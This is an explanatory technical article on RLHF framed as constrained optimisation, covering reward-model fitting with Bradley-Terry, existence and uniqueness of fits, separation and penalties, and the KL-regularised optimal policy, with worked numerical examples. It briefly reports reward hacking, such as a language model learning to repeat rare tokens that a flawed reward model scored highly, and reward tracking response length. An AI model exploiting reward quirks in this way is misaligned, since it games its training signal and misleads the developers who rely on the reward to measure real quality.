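# Training on data and on human preferences as one constrained optimisation problem

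## The two models and what it means to optimise them together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on text that people have written and on choices that people have made between alternative responses. Developers fit a language model to the text so that it can write responses, and fit a separate reward model to the choices to predict which responses people will prefer. They then train a system to score well with the reward model while staying close to the language model. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and it remains a standard stage in training chat models.

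That search is an optimisation problem, which may have no solution even in theory. Its constraints may contradict one another, or its best value may be infinite, or finite but impossible to reach. If there is a solution, there may be a great many. Which of these happens depends on the exact objective and on the constraints that developers put on the answer.

### Fitting a model to text

A language model assigns probabilities. Given a prompt x, it gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x). Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, so that the observed text becomes as probable as possible:

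maximise E_D[log π(y | x)]

Here E_D is the average over the data set D. Developers use this objective in pretraining, on a very large body of web text, and again in supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss function stays the same, but fine-tuning leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users rather than write their questions.

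Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that ten demonstrations contain A five times, B three times and C twice. Fitting the policy to these demonstrations means maximising 5 log π(A) + 3 log π(B) + 2 log π(C) over all distributions, which gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that, in general, a policy fitted to demonstrations alone gives each response its observed frequency.

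Behaviour that is common in training data is not always desirable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may well want a model to know about it, but a model that faithfully copied human text would assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Common programming mistakes pose the same problem. For this reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" with the aim of following instructions helpfully and safely. Better demonstrations help up to a point, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find that methods that infer goals from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator. People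 also often fail to demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

### Fitting a model to choices

Judging is easier than performing, so developers also ask people to compare. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, connects the scores to the choices:

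probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, people should choose B over A about 73% of the time, C over B equally often, and C over A about 88% of the time. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards.

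The fit is again one of maximum likelihood, over a set P of comparisons in which y⁺ is the response the labeler chose and y⁻ the one the labeler rejected:

maximise E_P[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

A finite best fit exists only under conditions on which responses beat which.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang and colleagues describe, set the pattern for much later work. Its reward model was a fine-tuned language model with the last layer removed, retrained to output a single number. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group almost as often, about 70% of the time. The reward model's score is therefore a noisy proxy for what people want.

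A reward model also needs something else to generate responses, because it can only score finished ones. Its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on. Lambert describes language models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave such text high scores.

### Expected reward, distance and convexity

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions in each situation. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete response, so the policy is the language model being trained. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the language model as it was after training on text. For a given prompt, the expected reward of a policy π is the average score of its responses. It equals the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses y, where π(y) is the probability of y and r(y)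 is its score.

For the three responses, the reference model has expected reward 0.5·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.7. Suppose that only reward counts. Moving a small amount ε of probability from A to C adds 2ε to the expected reward, and moving it from B to C adds ε. Any policy that leaves some probability on A or B can therefore be improved, so the only maximum puts all the probability on C, for an expected reward of 2. The result would be the same if the reference probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, because it doesn't depend on them. A system trained this way would give C every time, however rare C is in human text, and its quality would depend entirely on whether the reward model had scored C correctly.

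Keeping the reference model in play calls for a measure of how far a policy has moved from it. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over y of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

For two outcomes with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), using natural logarithms, KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2 ≈ 0.37, while KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log 5 ≈ 0.51. The divergence is therefore not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

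The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy often gives responses that are improbable under the reference model. The forward divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy rarely gives responses that are common under the reference model. For the policy that always answers C, the reverse divergence is log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, but the forward divergence is infinite because the policy never answers A, which the reference model gives half the time. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood training, amounts to minimising a forward divergence from the data distribution to the model.

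A developer can use the divergence as a constraint or as a penalty. With a constraint, the developer maximises E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ δ, which excludes every policy whose divergence exceeds the cap δ. With a penalty, the developer maximises E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), which allows every policy but subtracts its divergence, weighted by β, from its expected reward. When β = 1, always answering C scores 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, less than the reference model's 0.7. When β = 0.5, it scores about 1.20, more than the reference model. In both cases, the best policy keeps some probability on all three responses and has an exact formula.

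Convexity often determines whether such a problem is well behaved. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of all policies is convex, since mixing two probability distributions gives another. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its ends. Minimising a strictly convex function over a convex set has at most one solution, because if two points tied for best, the point halfway between them would be better than both. The same argument applies to maximising a strictly concave function, which is a strictly convex function with its sign flipped. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so maximising it alone can have more than one solution. Subtracting β times the reverse divergence, which is strictly convex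 in the policy, makes the objective strictly concave.

All this holds in distribution space, where every policy is available. Real training adjusts the network's weights, and in this parameter space the problem is usually no longer convex. This can happen even with a single weight. If w controls a choice between A and C through π(C) = σ(w), the expected reward 2·π(C) is linear in π(C) but S-shaped in w, so it is neither convex nor concave in w.

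### Four questions to ask of an objective

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call a point feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. The optimal value is the best value that feasible points can reach or approach, and a feasible point is optimal if it reaches that value. These definitions don't guarantee that a feasible point exists, that the optimal value is finite, that any feasible point reaches it, or that only one does. Each of the small problems below fails one of these four conditions and satisfies the ones listed before it.

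| Question | A problem that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does any feasible point exist? | Maximise expected reward with π(A) ≥ 0.5 and π(C) ≥ 0.6 | The probabilities would add up to at least 1.1 |
| Is the best value finite? | Maximise r(C) − r(A) over all possible scores | The gap can grow without limit |
| Does a feasible point attain it? | Maximise expected reward over policies that give A, B and C each more than zero | Policies can come as close to 2 as they like but never reach it |
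| Is that point the only one? | Maximise expected reward with rewards 0, 2 and 2 | Every split between B and C earns 2 |

A problem is well defined if it has a feasible point, a finite best value and a solution that attains it. The solution need not be unique.

An unattained maximum is normal for a language model trained on reward alone. The last layer of such a network computes probabilities from exponentials, which are always positive, so with finite weights the model can approach the policy "always C" but never reach it. Training does not report an error when this happens. The weights keep growing in magnitude, and the result depends on when someone stops the training. Ties don't produce an error either. The algorithm settles on one of the solutions, and which one may depend on the starting point or the learning rate. However, a continuous objective always attains its best value on a feasible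 set that is non-empty, closed and bounded, and the set of all distributions over finitely many responses is closed and bounded.

### Four ways to combine the models

The oldest arrangement for language models runs the fits in sequence. This is the standard three-stage RLHF pipeline:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: π₀ maximises E_D[log π(y | x)].
2. Reward modelling: r maximises E_P[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].
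3. Reinforcement learning: π maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in the first stage, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third, and some 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. The last stage starts from π₀ and repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely, using proximal policy optimisation. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training recipes have since grown much longer. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 that go through many rounds of training, with further reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Most RLHF implementations still include a KL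 term that ties the policy to a reference model.

InstructGPT's final version also added a piece to the third stage. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public benchmarks, among them reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed the original text-prediction objective back in. The result is a weighted sum of losses:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ·E_pretrain[log π(z)]

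Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight on the old objective. Data now enters twice, through the reference model and through the added term. When γ = 0, the objective reduces to that of the ordinary third stage.

In both versions the reward model learns from comparisons only, although demonstrations also carry information about what people like. Li and colleagues object to this waste, which hurts most when good comparisons are scarce, and put the two fits into a single nested problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

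maximise over r: w·E_D[log π_r(y | x)] + E_P[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))], where π_r maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The outer problem chooses the rewards. The inner problem finds the policy those rewards would produce, and the outer objective then measures how well that policy fits the demonstrations. Setting the weight w to zero removes this measurement, leaving the pipeline's reward-modelling stage followed by its reinforcement-learning stage.

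Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, goes further and merges the two models into one. It has no separate reward model. In place of a score it uses β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does:

maximise over π: E_P[log σ(β·log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β·log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4. The probability of C has doubled and that of A has halved, so with β = 1 the policy now implies that people prefer C to A four times out of five. The same network writes the responses and predicts the choices, and fitting it takes one pass of ordinary supervised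 training on the comparisons. Developers can also add a weighted likelihood term to the merged objective, as in the versions of DPO described by Li and colleagues and by Lambert. This term holds up the absolute probability of good text, which the DPO formula alone doesn't do because it depends only on ratios.

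## When the preference model has a single best fit

Reinforcement learning treats the reward model's scores as fixed, so any uncertainty about them carries over to the policy. Whether human comparisons determine the scores depends more on which responses beat which than on the number of comparisons.

### A concave likelihood with one flat direction

Suppose that each response i to a single prompt has its own score r_i, and that people preferred i to j on W_ij occasions. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of all the recorded choices:

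ℓ(r) = sum over all ordered pairs (i, j) of W_ij · log σ(r_i − r_j)

The second derivative of log σ(t) is −σ(t)·σ(−t), which is always negative, so log σ is strictly concave. Each term of ℓ applies log σ to a difference of scores, which is linear in the scores, so each term is concave in the scores. A sum of concave functions is concave, so any local maximum of ℓ is a global one.

It does have a flat direction. If n_ij is the total number of comparisons between i and j, then the second derivative of ℓ along a direction v is

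− sum over pairs i < j of n_ij · σ(r_i − r_j) · σ(r_j − r_i) · (v_i − v_j)²

This is zero only if v_i = v_j for every pair that people compared. If a chain of comparisons links any two responses, all the v_i must then be equal, so ℓ curves downwards in every direction except that of a common shift. Adding the same constant c to every r_i leaves ℓ unchanged, since (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j, so if a best fit exists, there are infinitely many.

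A normalisation removes this freedom. One option is to require the scores to sum to zero, which turns 0, 1 and 2 into −1, 0 and 1. Another is to fix one response's score at zero. The fitted differences are the same either way, but the precision of the individual scores depends on the choice. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. If the response fixed at zero is poorly chosen, its uncertainty can spread to all the other scores.

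### Ford's condition

A concave function has no local maximum that isn't also global, but it may have no maximum at all. For example, log σ(t) is concave, and it rises towards zero as t increases without ever reaching it.

A finite best fit exists, and is unique after normalisation, exactly when every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves each group with an item that beat one in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Ford published this condition in 1957 in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*. Zermelo had proved the same result in 1929, as Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*.

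To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no item in some group ever lost to an item outside it, and add t to every score in the group. This doesn't change the probabilities of comparisons within the group or among the remaining items, but as t increases, each win by an item in the group over one outside it becomes more probable. If the data include such a win, the likelihood keeps rising with t, so no finite scores maximise it. If no item in the group was compared with an item outside it, changing t doesn't affect the likelihood, so there is no unique best fit.

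The condition is also sufficient. If the highest and lowest of the m items' scores differ by R, then two neighbouring scores in the sorted list differ by at least R/(m − 1). By Ford's condition, some item below that gap beat an item above it, and the model gives this upset a log-probability below −R/(m − 1). No term of ℓ is positive, so ℓ is also below −R/(m − 1). With N comparisons, equal scores give ℓ = −N·log 2, so scores that differ by more than (m − 1)·N·log 2 are worse than equal scores. The search can therefore be restricted to a closed and bounded set, where ℓ attains its maximum. Since ℓ curves downwards in every direction except the common shift, the maximum is unique up to that shift.

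Connected comparisons ensure that there is at most one best fit, but not that one exists. Suppose people compare every pair among A, B and C a thousand times, and C wins all two thousand of its comparisons. The comparison graph has every possible link, yet the split between C and the other two fails Ford's condition. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recall that at the best fit, each item's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. An undefeated item would therefore need to win each comparison with probability exactly one, and no finite gap in scores gives that.

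Upsets therefore keep the scores finite. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from an assumption that helps explain this: each annotator adds a personal bias to a response's true utility, and the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. On this reading, the unit of the scores is the spread of human disagreement, so if nobody disagrees about C, there is nothing to measure its lead against. But disagreement doesn't guarantee a good fit. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, Ford's condition holds and the unique best fit gives all three the same score, which hides the cycle.

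### A response that never loses

Suppose there are four comparisons in which C beat A, C beat B, and A and B each beat the other once. By symmetry A and B should share a score, so the only unknown is C's lead over them, s. The likelihood of the four results is σ(s)²/4, which equals 0.063 at s = 0, 0.134 at s = 1, 0.194 at s = 2 and 0.247 at s = 5. It approaches 0.25 as s grows, but no finite s reaches that value.

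Statisticians call this separation. Butler and Whelan show how to work out its consequences from the record of wins. If chains of wins run both ways between two items, as they do for A and B, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, as from C to A, the fitted probability that the first item beats the second is 1. If no chain runs in either direction, the probability is arbitrary, as it would be for A and B if they had never been compared. A standard graph algorithm can find the chains before fitting starts. This check is useful because an iterative fitting procedure gives no clear warning that some of the estimates do not exist. Butler and Whelan write that this is the usual reason such a procedure hits its iteration limit.

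Now add a squared penalty with weight λ:

maximise ℓ(r) − (λ/2)·(r_A² + r_B² + r_C²)

The penalty is strictly convex and grows without limit in every direction, while ℓ never exceeds zero. The new objective is therefore strictly concave and falls towards minus infinity far from the origin, so it has exactly one maximum, whatever the results of the comparisons. The penalty also takes care of the normalisation, since among all shifted copies of a set of scores, the copy that sums to zero has the smallest sum of squares. Here that means −s/3 for A and B and 2s/3 for C, and the objective becomes 2·log σ(s) − 2·log 2 − λs²/3. Setting its derivative to zero gives

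s·(1 + e^s) = 3/λ

For s ≥ 0 the left side rises steadily from zero to infinity, so there is one solution for each positive λ.

| Penalty weight λ | C's lead s | Probability that people prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 4.24 | 0.99 |
| 0 | no finite value | tends to 1 |

The four comparisons put C first in every row. How far ahead it comes is up to whoever chose λ.

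Separation does the most harm when the undefeated response is not the best one. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first two a thousand times, but the first and third only once. The third option wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood puts it infinitely far ahead despite the thousand comparisons between the other two, and a policy trained on the scores converges to an option with a true reward of 0. The paper's remedy is to gradually replace the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence.

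Statisticians have several other ways of forcing a finite fit. One is to put a prior distribution on the scores. With a Gaussian prior, the most probable scores are the same as those given by the squared penalty. Another is to cap the scores' absolute size, but this requires knowing a sensible cap in advance, and in the example C's score would equal the cap. A third is to add a small number ε of imaginary wins in both directions. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, adds them only to pairs that were compared, and proves that a unique fit then exists exactly when the comparison graph is connected. For A, B and C this gives s = log((1 + ε)/ε), or 2.40 when ε = 0.1.

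Such details can change the order of the items as well as the gaps between them. An earlier method adds ε imaginary wins to every pair, even pairs that never met. In a four-item example from Yan, that method ranks item 2 above item 4 when ε = 0.1 and below it when ε = 0.5. When the imaginary wins are added only to pairs that met, the order in this example stays the same for every value Yan tried, from 0.001 to 2.

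### How many comparisons it takes

Ford's condition can only be checked once the results are in, but someone planning a data set would want to know in advance how likely it is to hold. Bong and Rinaldo give a general bound for d items and n comparisons, based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the comparisons are expected to reveal about the scores. If the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2·log(d)/n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d, or 2% for 10,000 items. The eigenvalue is small when the comparison graph is nearly split in two, and also when the comparisons that join the two parts have nearly certain outcomes, so upsets are rare.

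Much of the theory assumes that every pair has the same chance p of being compared. For this case, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the known requirements on p are now as weak as they can be. All the scores can be estimated accurately at once when p is of the order log(n)/n, where n is now the number of items. With fewer comparisons, the graph tends to be disconnected. The result holds for both plain and penalised maximum likelihood.

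Real comparisons are seldom so evenly spread. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, October 2026) drops this assumption and lets the chance of a comparison vary from pair to pair. If n times the smallest chance grows faster than (log n)² and the true scores stay within a bounded range, then with probability tending to one, the best fit exists, is unique and has an error that shrinks to zero for every pair at the same time.

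Their bound on the error of a score difference has two parts. The first depends on the two items being compared. If each comparison is treated as a wire and all wires have equal resistance, this part grows with the electrical resistance between the two items, which is low when many short chains of comparisons join them. The second part depends on the whole comparison graph and is large if the graph is easy to cut in two. The difference between two items that were never compared directly can therefore be estimated well if enough other items connect them.

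### One comparison per prompt

Data sets for reward models are far less dense than this. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where people had compared the answers of 130 language models 1.7 million times, which is more than 26,000 comparisons for each model. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N·log N. Responses to different prompts are never compared.

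Ford's condition fails within each prompt because the chosen response never lost. Even a labeler's full ranking of nine responses, like those used for InstructGPT, fails it, because the top response beat all the others. If every response had a free score, maximum likelihood would push every gap between scores to infinity. Systems that do fit free scores therefore need a penalty. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system that scores a coding agent's attempts at a single task by comparing them with one another, using 20 comparisons for eight attempts. The system puts a squared penalty on the scores and re-centres them after each iteration.

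A neural reward model computes every score with the same features and weights, as r(x, y) = w·h(x, y), where h is the list of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and w is the list of weights in the last layer. Suppose there is only one feature, equal to 1 if the response cites a source and 0 otherwise, and that each of ten prompts has one comparison between a citing and a non-citing response. If labelers chose the citing response seven times, the likelihood is σ(w)⁷·σ(−w)³, which is maximised only at w = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. No prompt satisfies Ford's condition on its own, but the fit is finite and unique because the three comparisons that went the other way serve as upsets. If labelers had chosen the citing response all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as w grew, and there would be no finite best fit.

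The same rule holds with many features. If the features are fixed and not redundant on the data, a finite best w exists unless some weights rank at least one training pair correctly and none incorrectly, counting a tie as neither. Large networks can often find such weights. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying w by any number above one raises the likelihood, so no finite w is best.

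As with a policy trained on reward alone, the result then depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues cite an observation from the InstructGPT work that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after a single pass through the data, which is a reason to stop there. Early stopping acts much like a penalty. In the example with A, B and C, if gradient ascent starts from equal scores and takes small steps, C's lead s follows the curve s + e^s = 1 + 3t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The lead is 1.07 at t = 1, 3.32 at t = 10 and 5.69 at t = 100. Training ten times as long has roughly the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

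Stopping a neural network's training early also favours some comparisons over others. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of the update from a pair depends on both how wrong the prediction was and how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are. If these representations are similar, the pair changes the weights little, even if the model ranks the responses wrongly.

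Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed the drift towards infinity in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. As they trained 3-billion-parameter reward models, the size of the last layer's weights barely changed, but the distance between the representations of chosen and rejected responses kept growing. They added a penalty on the square of the average reward in each training batch. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with this penalty gained more than five percentage points on hard preference-prediction tasks, and a policy trained with that reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and won 7% more often on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

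The penalty sets the general level of the scores, much as a sum-to-zero rule does, but it doesn't limit the gap between them. Scores of +t for the chosen response and −t for the rejected one average to zero, so they incur no penalty however large t becomes. If the scores could vary freely, separated data would therefore still have no finite fit. The measured gains must come from the penalty's effect on how the network learns.

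A prior can more directly influence what the network relies on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from sparse factors and treats them as uncertain, so that noisy comparisons don't produce overconfident scores. On a difficult test set, the correlation between a response's length and its reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under the ordinary approach, a network comes to predict preferences accurately as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features and that training ends close to the global optimum. The proof requires capping the measure of error, because a single mistake made with complete confidence would otherwise count as infinite.

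### One set of scores, many sets of weights

Even when the data determine the scores, they rarely determine the network's weights. In the citation example, the model could have two layers with one weight each, so that the score is u·v for a response with a source and 0 for one without. The best fit then has u·v = 0.85, which holds for (1, 0.85), (2, 0.425), (−1, −0.85) and infinitely many other pairs. A squared penalty on the weights narrows the choice to two equally good solutions, one with u and v both positive and one with both negative. Larger networks have many more such symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes neither the scores nor the penalty. A penalty on all the weights still guarantees that a best fit exists, but not that it is unique, because the objective is not concave in the weights.

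This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless if the different weights give the same score to every possible response, but often the scores match only on the training data. Suppose the responses with sources were always the longer ones. The comparisons would then determine the sum of the weights on citation and length, but not how it divides between them. One model might reward sources and another length, and both would fit the comparisons equally well. But they would give different scores to a long response without a source, which a policy could easily produce during training.

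### Which ambiguities reach the policy

The constant that Bradley-Terry leaves open doesn't change which policy is best. Adding c(x) to every score for prompt x raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by exactly c(x), because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The KL term doesn't involve the scores, so every policy's objective rises by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove as a lemma that the best policy stays the same, which lets DPO fit the same preference model without knowing the constant. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so nobody has to decide whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. It can still affect training, and developers often subtract a baseline because badly centred rewards make the updates noisier.

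Changing the scale of the scores changes the best policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. When β = 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy gives C a probability of 0.53 if the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and 0.80 if they are 0, 2 and 4. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is true for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for finding the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model.

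Separated data do not determine this scale. The fits for λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the table all use the same four comparisons. With the same β and reference model, they lead to policies that answer C with probability 0.38, 0.74 and 0.95. For any fixed β, this probability goes to one as λ goes to zero.

Missing comparisons between responses to the same prompt also affect the policy. If labelers sometimes preferred A to B and sometimes B to A, but never compared either with C, the likelihood is the same for any score C might have, and the best policy could produce C almost never, almost always, or anything in between. A squared penalty would give C a score of zero, equal to the average of A and B, though no labeler expressed that preference. In a neural reward model, shared features determine C's score instead, and demonstrations can supply some of the missing evidence. Most responses a policy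 writes during training are like C, because they are new and no one has compared them with anything.

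## Capping or penalising the distance from the data-fitted model

Suppose that the scores are now fixed, whatever their faults, and that the reference model gives every response to a prompt some probability. A developer can balance reward against distance from the reference model in three ways:

1. Maximise E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ δ.
2. Maximise E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), with β > 0.
3. Minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[r] ≥ R.

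Here R is a floor, the least expected reward the developer will accept. Outside a few exceptional cases, all three problems have the same solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = sum over y of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z makes the results add up to one.

### Deriving the formula and proving it

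In the penalised form, moving a small amount of probability from one response to another changes the expected reward in proportion to the difference in r, and the penalty in proportion to the difference in β·log(π/π₀). At a best policy, no such move in either direction can improve the objective, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, which must be 1/Z because the probabilities add up to one. No response has zero probability at the optimum, because the divergence falls at an unbounded rate as a response's probability first rises from zero.

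This shows what a best policy must look like. To prove that π* really is the best, take logarithms in the formula, which gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r in the penalised objective yields an identity that holds for every policy π:

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β·log Z doesn't depend on π. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the best value is β·log Z. The result is much older than language models. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) states it for any finite set of outcomes, and *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces it to Gibbs's work on the foundations of statistical physics. If there are infinitely many responses, Z can be infinite, and then the formula doesn't define a policy.

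Here is the calculation for the three responses when β = 1:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| exp(reward) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 | |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.815 | 1.478 | Z = 2.793 |
| Best policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1 |

The expected reward is 1.35, up from the reference model's 0.7, and the divergence is 0.32 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The objective is therefore 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03, which is log 2.793, in agreement with the identity. The policy that always answers C has a divergence from π* of −log 0.529 = 0.64, so by the same identity its objective is 1.03 − 0.64 = 0.39, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

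The other two problems need only one more line. Let δ* and R* be the divergence and expected reward of π*. Every other policy has a lower penalised objective, which rearranges to

E_π[r] − R* < β·(KL(π ‖ π₀) − δ*)

If π's distance from the reference model is at most δ*, the right side is zero or negative, so π has less expected reward than π*. If π's expected reward is at least R*, the left side is zero or positive, so π is further from the reference model than π* is. So π* is the only solution of both the capped problem with δ = δ* and the floor problem with R = R*.

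Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive the floor version with a Lagrange multiplier equal to 1/β. They take this correspondence with RLHF as a sign that RLHF can narrow a model to a small set of high-scoring responses. The exact solution is less narrow than that suggests, because two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Any narrowing has to come from differences in reward, a small β, or training that misses the optimum. In Pan and colleagues' tests on four small models, standard preference training lowered an average diversity score in three and raised it in one. The models scored around 40, and no score changed by more than about 1.5 points.

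### How the solution moves with β

| β | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.61 |

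As β decreases, B's probability rises and then falls, because a response gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average. B has a reward of 1, and the average passes 1 when β is about 2.2, so B's probability peaks there at 32%.

The probability of low-scoring responses falls exponentially with their gap from the top score. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), if the best response in a group scores Δ less than the best response overall, the group's probability is at most exp(−Δ/β) times the ratio of the group's reference probability to that of the top-scoring responses. For A at β = 0.5, this bound is 2.5·e^(−4) ≈ 0.046, and the actual probability is 0.037.

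Expected reward and divergence both increase as β falls, and for a small step the extra reward is β times the extra divergence in nats. Around β = 1, loosening a cap from 0.32 to 0.33 nats adds about 0.01 to the best attainable reward. Around β = 0.2, the same gain would take five times as much extra divergence. In constrained optimisation, β is called the Lagrange multiplier of the KL cap.

### Which β goes with which cap

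As β falls from infinity to zero, the divergence in the example rises continuously from 0 to log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so each cap strictly between these limits corresponds to exactly one β. For example, a cap of 0.5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.78, which gives the policy (0.118, 0.258, 0.624) and an expected reward of 1.51.

This β depends on the rewards and the reference model, and there is usually no formula for it, so a developer who fixes β in advance doesn't know how far the policy will move. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This imposes a cap through a penalty, and it relies on the divergence always falling when β rises. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training at some level of divergence also regularises, though only implicitly, and cites experiments suggesting that the difference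 may not matter much. But a run without a penalty needn't pass through the policies in the table.

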